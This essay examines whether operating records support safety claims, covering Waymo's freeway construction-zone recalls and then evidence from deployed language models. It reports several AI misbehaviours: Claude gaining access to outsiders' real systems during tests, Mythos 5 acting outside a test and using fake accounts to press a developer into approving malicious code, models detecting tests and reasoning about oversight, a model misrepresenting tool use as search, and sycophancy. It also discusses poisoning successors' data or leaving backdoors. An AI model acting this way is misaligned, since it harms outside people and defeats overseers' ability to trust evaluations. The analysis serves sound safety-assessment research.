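The June recall covered 3,871 cars, which was every Waymo car able to drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo said the May entries into construction zones could have happened because the software failed to recognise the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The remedy improved recognition, changed those priorities and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also introduced better checks for planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one.

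All cars capable of driverless operation had the remedy by 29 June, so the October and November entries happened in cars that already had it. Waymo had started returning to freeways on 25 June, and Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported in late July that rides were restarting.

The exact versions are harder to establish. The June report gives only the generation of the driving system, the fifth, and no release number. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) says the November recall covers the fifth and sixth generations. One generation can run many software releases, so knowing the generation is not enough to assign miles to a version.

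Sources disagree even on the order of events in November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November, the day before the update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Wilkins and Rivers, 2026) draws on the recall filing, which puts the last three entries after the update. The later date also fits the California regulator's account, so the update probably didn't prevent those entries.

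KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the California DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving from 11 November because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. The DMV also mentioned a Waymo car that seemed to try to get past police patrol cars that were slowing the traffic behind them. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, although the order applied only in California.

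On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls covering 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. It has no final remedy yet, and the cars are staying off freeways for now. The other concerns police directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. Waymo finished updating its cars for this problem on 6 November.

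### Why the crash totals gave no warning

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries, so they add nothing to its injury or airbag counts. If a car drove through a construction zone without hitting a worker, those miles count as miles without a crash. These counts were sensible for comparing crash rates, but they could not detect this failure until it caused an injury or set off an airbag.

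The benchmark also covers only surface streets. Waymo says that its freeway miles are still too limited for a comparison, and neither its safety page nor the June recall report gives a total. If freeways made up a tenth of the 50 million miles that Waymo drove per quarter, it would have driven about 8 million freeway miles in the five months before the first Phoenix entry. Even without a death, that would be too few miles to rule out a death rate 30 times the national one.

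This fault should be measured per closure rather than per mile, because a car can enter a closed lane only where there is one. Each closure that a car meets is a demand. Thirteen entries by May would be a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 if Waymo's cars had met 13,000 closures, but 1 in 10 if they had met 130. Without this count, we also can't tell whether the June remedy reduced the failure rate. Eleven entries between October and early November could still be an improvement on 13 in the spring, because the cars may have met many more closures in the autumn.

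The 13 spring entries happened on only three days, with five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. We would expect this clustering from cars that share a fault and meet the same closure. Treating the entries as 13 independent failures would overstate how precisely the rate is known.

Potter reports that Waymo pointed to its 95% reduction in serious crashes and called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents". The crash record is strong evidence about common dangers on city streets, such as turning across traffic or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, because the cars have encountered them many times. But it is weak evidence about freeway closures, because freeways are a new operational design domain in which the driving system began with almost no record. The DMV was therefore right to give the overall crash rate little weight when it considered freeways, and the ban is no reason to doubt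 the results on surface streets.

Other recalls also concerned conditions hidden in the totals. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. These failures show that a fleet can drive hundreds of millions of miles without testing a familiar hazard well. They don't prove that the risks of driving are heavy-tailed, because the developers could have listed floods and construction zones in advance.

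Before it reopens the freeways to Waymo's driverless cars, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It hasn't published a numerical target. If it asked for 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 different closures without entering any. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, so it can collect some of these encounters without relying on the software alone to protect road workers.

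### Adding up miles across releases

The 271.3 million miles come from many software releases, which would be a serious defect for an applicant under IEC 61508. Waymo argues that splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each part for a useful comparison. It also points out that its mileage has grown quickly, so recent driving makes up a large share of the total. Finally, it notes that car safety researchers routinely pool different products, as in studies of automatic emergency braking that combine systems from several manufacturers.

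Waymo also uses its crash comparison to estimate how the service has affected road safety so far, but relies on its safety case and tests of each candidate to decide whether a new release is safe enough to deploy. This distinction is sound. The pooled total is a fair measure of the service's effect to date, but a poor basis for judging a new release.

Miles driven before a fault existed are no evidence about that fault, which is the objection Littlewood and Ladkin make to pooling operating history in conventional software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), for example, concerns Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The affected software began with a release on 20 August 2025 and ended with one on 5 November. No number of miles driven past school buses by earlier releases could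 have revealed a fault introduced in August.

The later release may not have solved the problem either. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, and that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed. NHTSA needs to compare the cars' behaviour at school buses before and after the update, so a total across releases doesn't help.

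Pooling can also hide a bad release. Suppose one release drove 20 million miles and had serious crashes as often as human drivers do. It would have about four, raising Waymo's total from three to seven, but the headline reduction would still be 88%.

Averages can hide improvement too. Waymo's page includes an older count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Subtracting this from the June 2026 total leaves 46 crashes in the next 200.2 million miles, or 0.23 per million. Unless Waymo changed what it counts, the rate fell by more than half, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A move to easier streets is also unlikely to explain the drop, because the human benchmark hardly changed. The pooled rate of 0.29 therefore overstates the crash rate of the newer cars.

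The argument that a single release has too few crashes to judge its safety was stronger when Waymo drove less. At about 4 million miles a week, a release that runs for four weeks covers 16 million miles. Human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo, at its average rate, would have about 11. That would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the release's injury crash rate was at least 70% below the human rate. Serious crashes are still too rare for such a comparison, because even having none in 16 million miles would be barely enough to show a rate below the human benchmark.

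Waymo could therefore publish injury and airbag crashes by release, or at least by quarter, and keep the pooled figures for serious crashes. Waymo says on its page that more mileage will make it possible to study shorter periods. For deaths, even pooled data isn't enough. An assessor who wants to reduce the miles needed has to justify a prior belief, as in the conservative Bayesian calculations.

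### Miles with a driver watching

Tesla's cars have driven far more miles than Waymo's, but most of them under human supervision. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road and must be ready to take over. Tesla reports billions of these miles and compares their crash rate with that of other drivers.

The record of a supervised car is evidence about the software and the driver together. Suppose the software alone would have a serious crash every 100,000 miles, and drivers prevent 98 of every 100 such crashes. Together they would have a serious crash every 5 million miles. If Tesla removed the driver, the crash rate would be 50 times higher with no change to the software.

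The correction for unrecorded failures also works here. If drivers prevent a fraction c of the crashes that the software would cause, n supervised miles without a crash support a bound on the software's own crash rate of

λ ≈ 3 / [n(1 − c)]

at 95% confidence. With c at 99%, a billion supervised miles are worth only 10 million driverless ones.

The fraction c is hard to measure because takeover counts have the same weaknesses as disengagement counts. It can also fall as drivers grow less watchful. Owners choose when to use the system, and if they switch it off in heavy rain or near roadworks, the supervised miles will include few of these situations, which a driverless car would have to handle.

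Tesla's crash-counting rule and the gaps in its crash data add further uncertainty, but even with a better count, the driver's contribution would still be unknown. Supervised driving is a good way to find faults and collect unusual situations for testing, and it exposes the public to less risk than removing the driver at the start. But using it as evidence for driverless operation requires analyzing what the software would have done if the driver had not taken over in each case, which involves the difficulties of simulating other drivers.

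Waymo's cars also get human help. They can request information from remote staff in confusing situations, and Waymo says that this help is part of the reason it could expand safely. The company's record therefore reflects the cars together with their remote staff, maps and operating restrictions. If each staff member had to look after twice as many cars, the old miles would be weaker evidence about how long a car waits for an answer, even if the driving software stayed the same. While they wait, Waymo's cars have to do the driving themselves, without a supervising driver like Tesla's. If the software fails to avoid an imminent crash, the crash goes into Waymo's record, whereas an attentive Tesla driver may prevent it.

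## Can usage data support safety claims about general-purpose AI models?

Chatbots collect operating experience much faster than self-driving cars. Waymo took years to drive 300 million miles without a human driver. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) states that deployed language models process billions of queries a day.

If each conversation counts as a demand, a widely used model can receive a billion demands within weeks. A billion demands without a failure would support a failure probability of at most 3 in a billion per demand, at 95% confidence. The protection system planned for the UK EPR needed 3 billion failure-free demands to support its target. A popular chatbot could receive that many demands in a few months, though no reactor ever will.

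Every general-purpose model gives some wrong answers, so a safety claim has to name a particular kind of failure, such as giving a user working instructions for a nerve agent or breaking into a computer system. The usage record can support that claim only if someone has checked it for that failure and found none.

### What weakens a billion clean conversations

With the earlier correction for missed failures, a developer who notices only 1 in 10,000 serious failures can claim a failure rate no lower than 3 in 100,000 from a billion conversations with no observed failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a developer can miss even a break-in. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained access to outsiders' real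 systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. In August Anthropic came across transcripts that its search had left out and found a fourth incident in them, which had happened seven months earlier.

Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the four known incidents again but no others as severe. This is a useful check on the search, but finding four out of four shows only that the detection rate is at least about 47%, at 95% confidence. These incidents also happened in tests, where the transcript shows the break-in, whereas a transcript of ordinary use often doesn't show what the user did with the model's output.

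Model lifetimes are short too. OpenAI released four successive versions of its GPT-5 reasoning models between August 2025 and March 2026, or about one every two months. Even with a billion conversations in that time, two months is too short for slow harms to appear, such as a weakness in code that nobody exploits for a year. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that vendors can update a model without notice, so a business that builds on another company's model may not know which version produced its record.

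People also keep finding new uses for these models. Suppose a new use accounts for 1 conversation in a million, and the model fails every time it is used this way. The overall failure probability then rises to 1 in a million, over 300 times the upper bound calculated from the failure-free record.

### How Anthropic and METR use deployment experience

Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. Its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) left out most evidence from after the release of Claude Opus 4 so that the analysis would also apply to later models. The 2026 reports refer more explicitly to earlier models, with a section called "Experience with prior models" in the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, the February edition of the *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) and the April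 update on Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026). The news site SOFX reports that much of Anthropic's confidence in Opus 4.6 rests on that model's continuity with earlier, widely deployed models.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was "sufficiently similar" to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities to make dangerous hidden goals very unlikely. METR thought the changes in scale and training were too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It wanted empirical support, such as earlier experiments in which changes of that size had little effect on this kind of behaviour. Assessors of any retrained network likewise need evidence that the new version is no worse.

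METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly on the basis of usage. It would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". The lack of dramatic demonstrations is probably more informative than the lack of incidents, because METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do on its own, apart from a small survey of employees. Public use by many people trying to get impressive results from the model is a reasonable supplement to that survey.

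The absence of major incidents is weaker evidence, because some of the dangers in the report would not cause a visible incident within weeks. For example, a model could poison its successors' training data or leave backdoors in code for them to use.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Its Claim 3.1 is that experience with earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in these two. The argument is that Anthropic trained the earlier models in similar ways and saw no such misalignment in them. This depends on another claim in the report, that models are unlikely to be good at evading detection, because misaligned models that were good at it would also be expected to have a clean record. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly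 with scale.

### When a clean record reflects limited ability

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 risk report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

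Their reason matters for what the record is worth to a successor. A model causes harm of this kind if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

If a model completes a billion conversations without causing harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harm is about 3 per billion conversations. This rate is the product of how often the model attempts harm and how often its attempts succeed. If only 1 attempt in 10,000 would succeed, the record is still consistent with 30,000 attempts. A more capable successor that made attempts equally often but succeeded half the time could cause harm in 1.5 of every 100,000 conversations, which is 5,000 times the original bound. Similarly, the Therac-20's harmless record was no guide to the safety of the Therac-25, because the Therac-20 had hardware interlocks that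 prevented harm and the Therac-25 did not.

A developer can strengthen an argument from usage data by counting failed attempts to cause harm as well as actual harm. If a thorough search finds no attempts in a billion conversations, the developer can put a bound on the rate of attempts, which is more likely to carry over to a new model than the chance that an attempt succeeds. But a more capable model may also attempt things that its predecessor couldn't have planned, and may leave fewer traces.

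It is also getting harder to confirm that a model's abilities are limited. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detect increases in capability.

### Forecasting the worst query

Before release, a developer has only a small sample of queries. If 1,000 test queries produce no failure, under the zero-failure rule the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3 million failures in a billion queries. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, get more information from the same sample by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure.

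A language model picks its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses today may succeed on the ten-thousandth try. The chance that a given query produces a given behaviour is its elicitation probability. The researchers estimate this for every query in the sample and look at how the highest values grow as the sample gets larger. If p(n) is the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n exceeds, they find that approximately

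−ln p(n) = A × n^(−k)

They fit A and k to the ten highest values in the sample, then extend the curve to the number of queries expected in use.

Suppose p(n) is 1 in 1,000,000 for n = 100 and 1 in 10,000 for n = 1,000. As powers of ten these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5. The formula shrinks it by the same factor for every further tenfold increase:

| Queries (n) | Elicitation probability of the worst query, roughly | Source |
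|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Sample |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Sample |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who saw only the first two rows might think the model was safe. The total risk can also be high even when no single query is likely to elicit the behaviour. If each of a billion queries has a 1 in 100 million chance of eliciting it, the model will produce the behaviour about ten times.

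To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of replies. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were that close.

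The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. They were too low 34% of the time, which makes them less suitable for a safety claim than a confidence bound. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to the whole sample and not just its extremes, were too low 72% of the time.

The researchers also varied the model's standing instructions and gave it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On these questions, the forecast probability of the worst answer was off by only 0.05 on average. The researchers caution that such answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

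All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often be representative, but they note that attackers adapt and users find new applications, and they did not test their forecasts under a change in distribution. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million.

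### Running a new model on old conversations

OpenAI has tried the replay method on real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a conversation between a user and an older model, delete everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

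OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at what happened after release. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

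Replay predicted large changes well. Among the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 cases out of 13, compared with 7 out of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Overall, though, replay did only about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, because most rates had hardly changed. Replay's forecast was better in 11 of the 20 categories and worse in 9, and its average score was no better. Replay helps when the new version behaves differently, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

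The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, and they expect to reduce those differences. If the replay software had matched the live system perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, due to changes in what users asked.

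That is reassuring about ordinary changes from one release to the next, but the sample left out business customers, programmers who connect to the model directly, users who had opted out and conversations with attached files. For a typical category, rates also varied more within a release than between successive releases, possibly because OpenAI had updated the system prompt while the release was in service. A record averaged over a whole release may therefore not describe any exact version.

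Replay is harder when the model acts as an agent, because its actions would affect real files and websites. OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions using another model to imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session and code, a GPT-5.4-based judge could hardly tell simulated sessions from real ones.

Outsiders can't see private traffic, but they can use public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, and the main paper use WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data.

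According to OpenAI, replaying conversations can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million conversations, but would happen about 100 times in a billion.

### Conduct that depends on tests or stakes

A temperature sensor behaves the same in a laboratory as in a plant if the inputs are the same. So does a language model, but its inputs often contain signs that it is in a test, and its behaviour may depend on them. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as real use or a test. A separate monitor counted how often the model's written reasoning dealt with how it was being overseen:

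| Source of the task | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |

A good result on the last two rows may therefore be weak evidence about real use. METR made the same objection to the evidence on Opus 4.6, which relied heavily on artificial scenarios. Usage data largely avoids this problem because the conversations are real.

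Real conversations seldom give a model the chance to do serious damage. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100 million does. A billion conversations then contain about ten such chances, and if the model behaves well in all ten, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 26% on its probability of failure in these cases. The other 999,999,990 conversations add almost no evidence if the model behaves differently when the stakes are high.

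Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how differently a model can behave in an unusual setting. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its generally released models. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

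That is a failure rate of 21% in this setting. It does not estimate the rate in ordinary use, where this combination of task, access and missing safeguards is unusual. For the same reason, a clean record in ordinary use would not have predicted this rate.

XenoSpectrum adds that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have improved through training, or they may have recognised the test. Both explanations fit the test results, but they imply very different behaviour in real work. Usage data could help decide between them only if it included enough situations comparable to those in the tests.

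### Frequent, visible failures

Usage data is still the best evidence about failures that are common and easy to see, because no test suite covers everything that users do. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only under the full range of real use. The GPT-4o update, for example, passed its launch tests, but its flattery became obvious within days of release.

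Developers can also use known failures to build better tests. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI describes pausing the internal use of a new model after several incidents and building tests from those incidents. Models that did better on those tests then behaved more safely in real use.

A large number of conversations makes this kind of claim easier to support. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations will happen about 10,000 times in a billion, so a developer who notices only 1% of these failures still has about 100 cases to study. If the developer notices 150 cases in the next version's first billion conversations, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer then has good reason to think that the new version is worse, provided that users do much the same things with it and the failures are as easy to notice as before.
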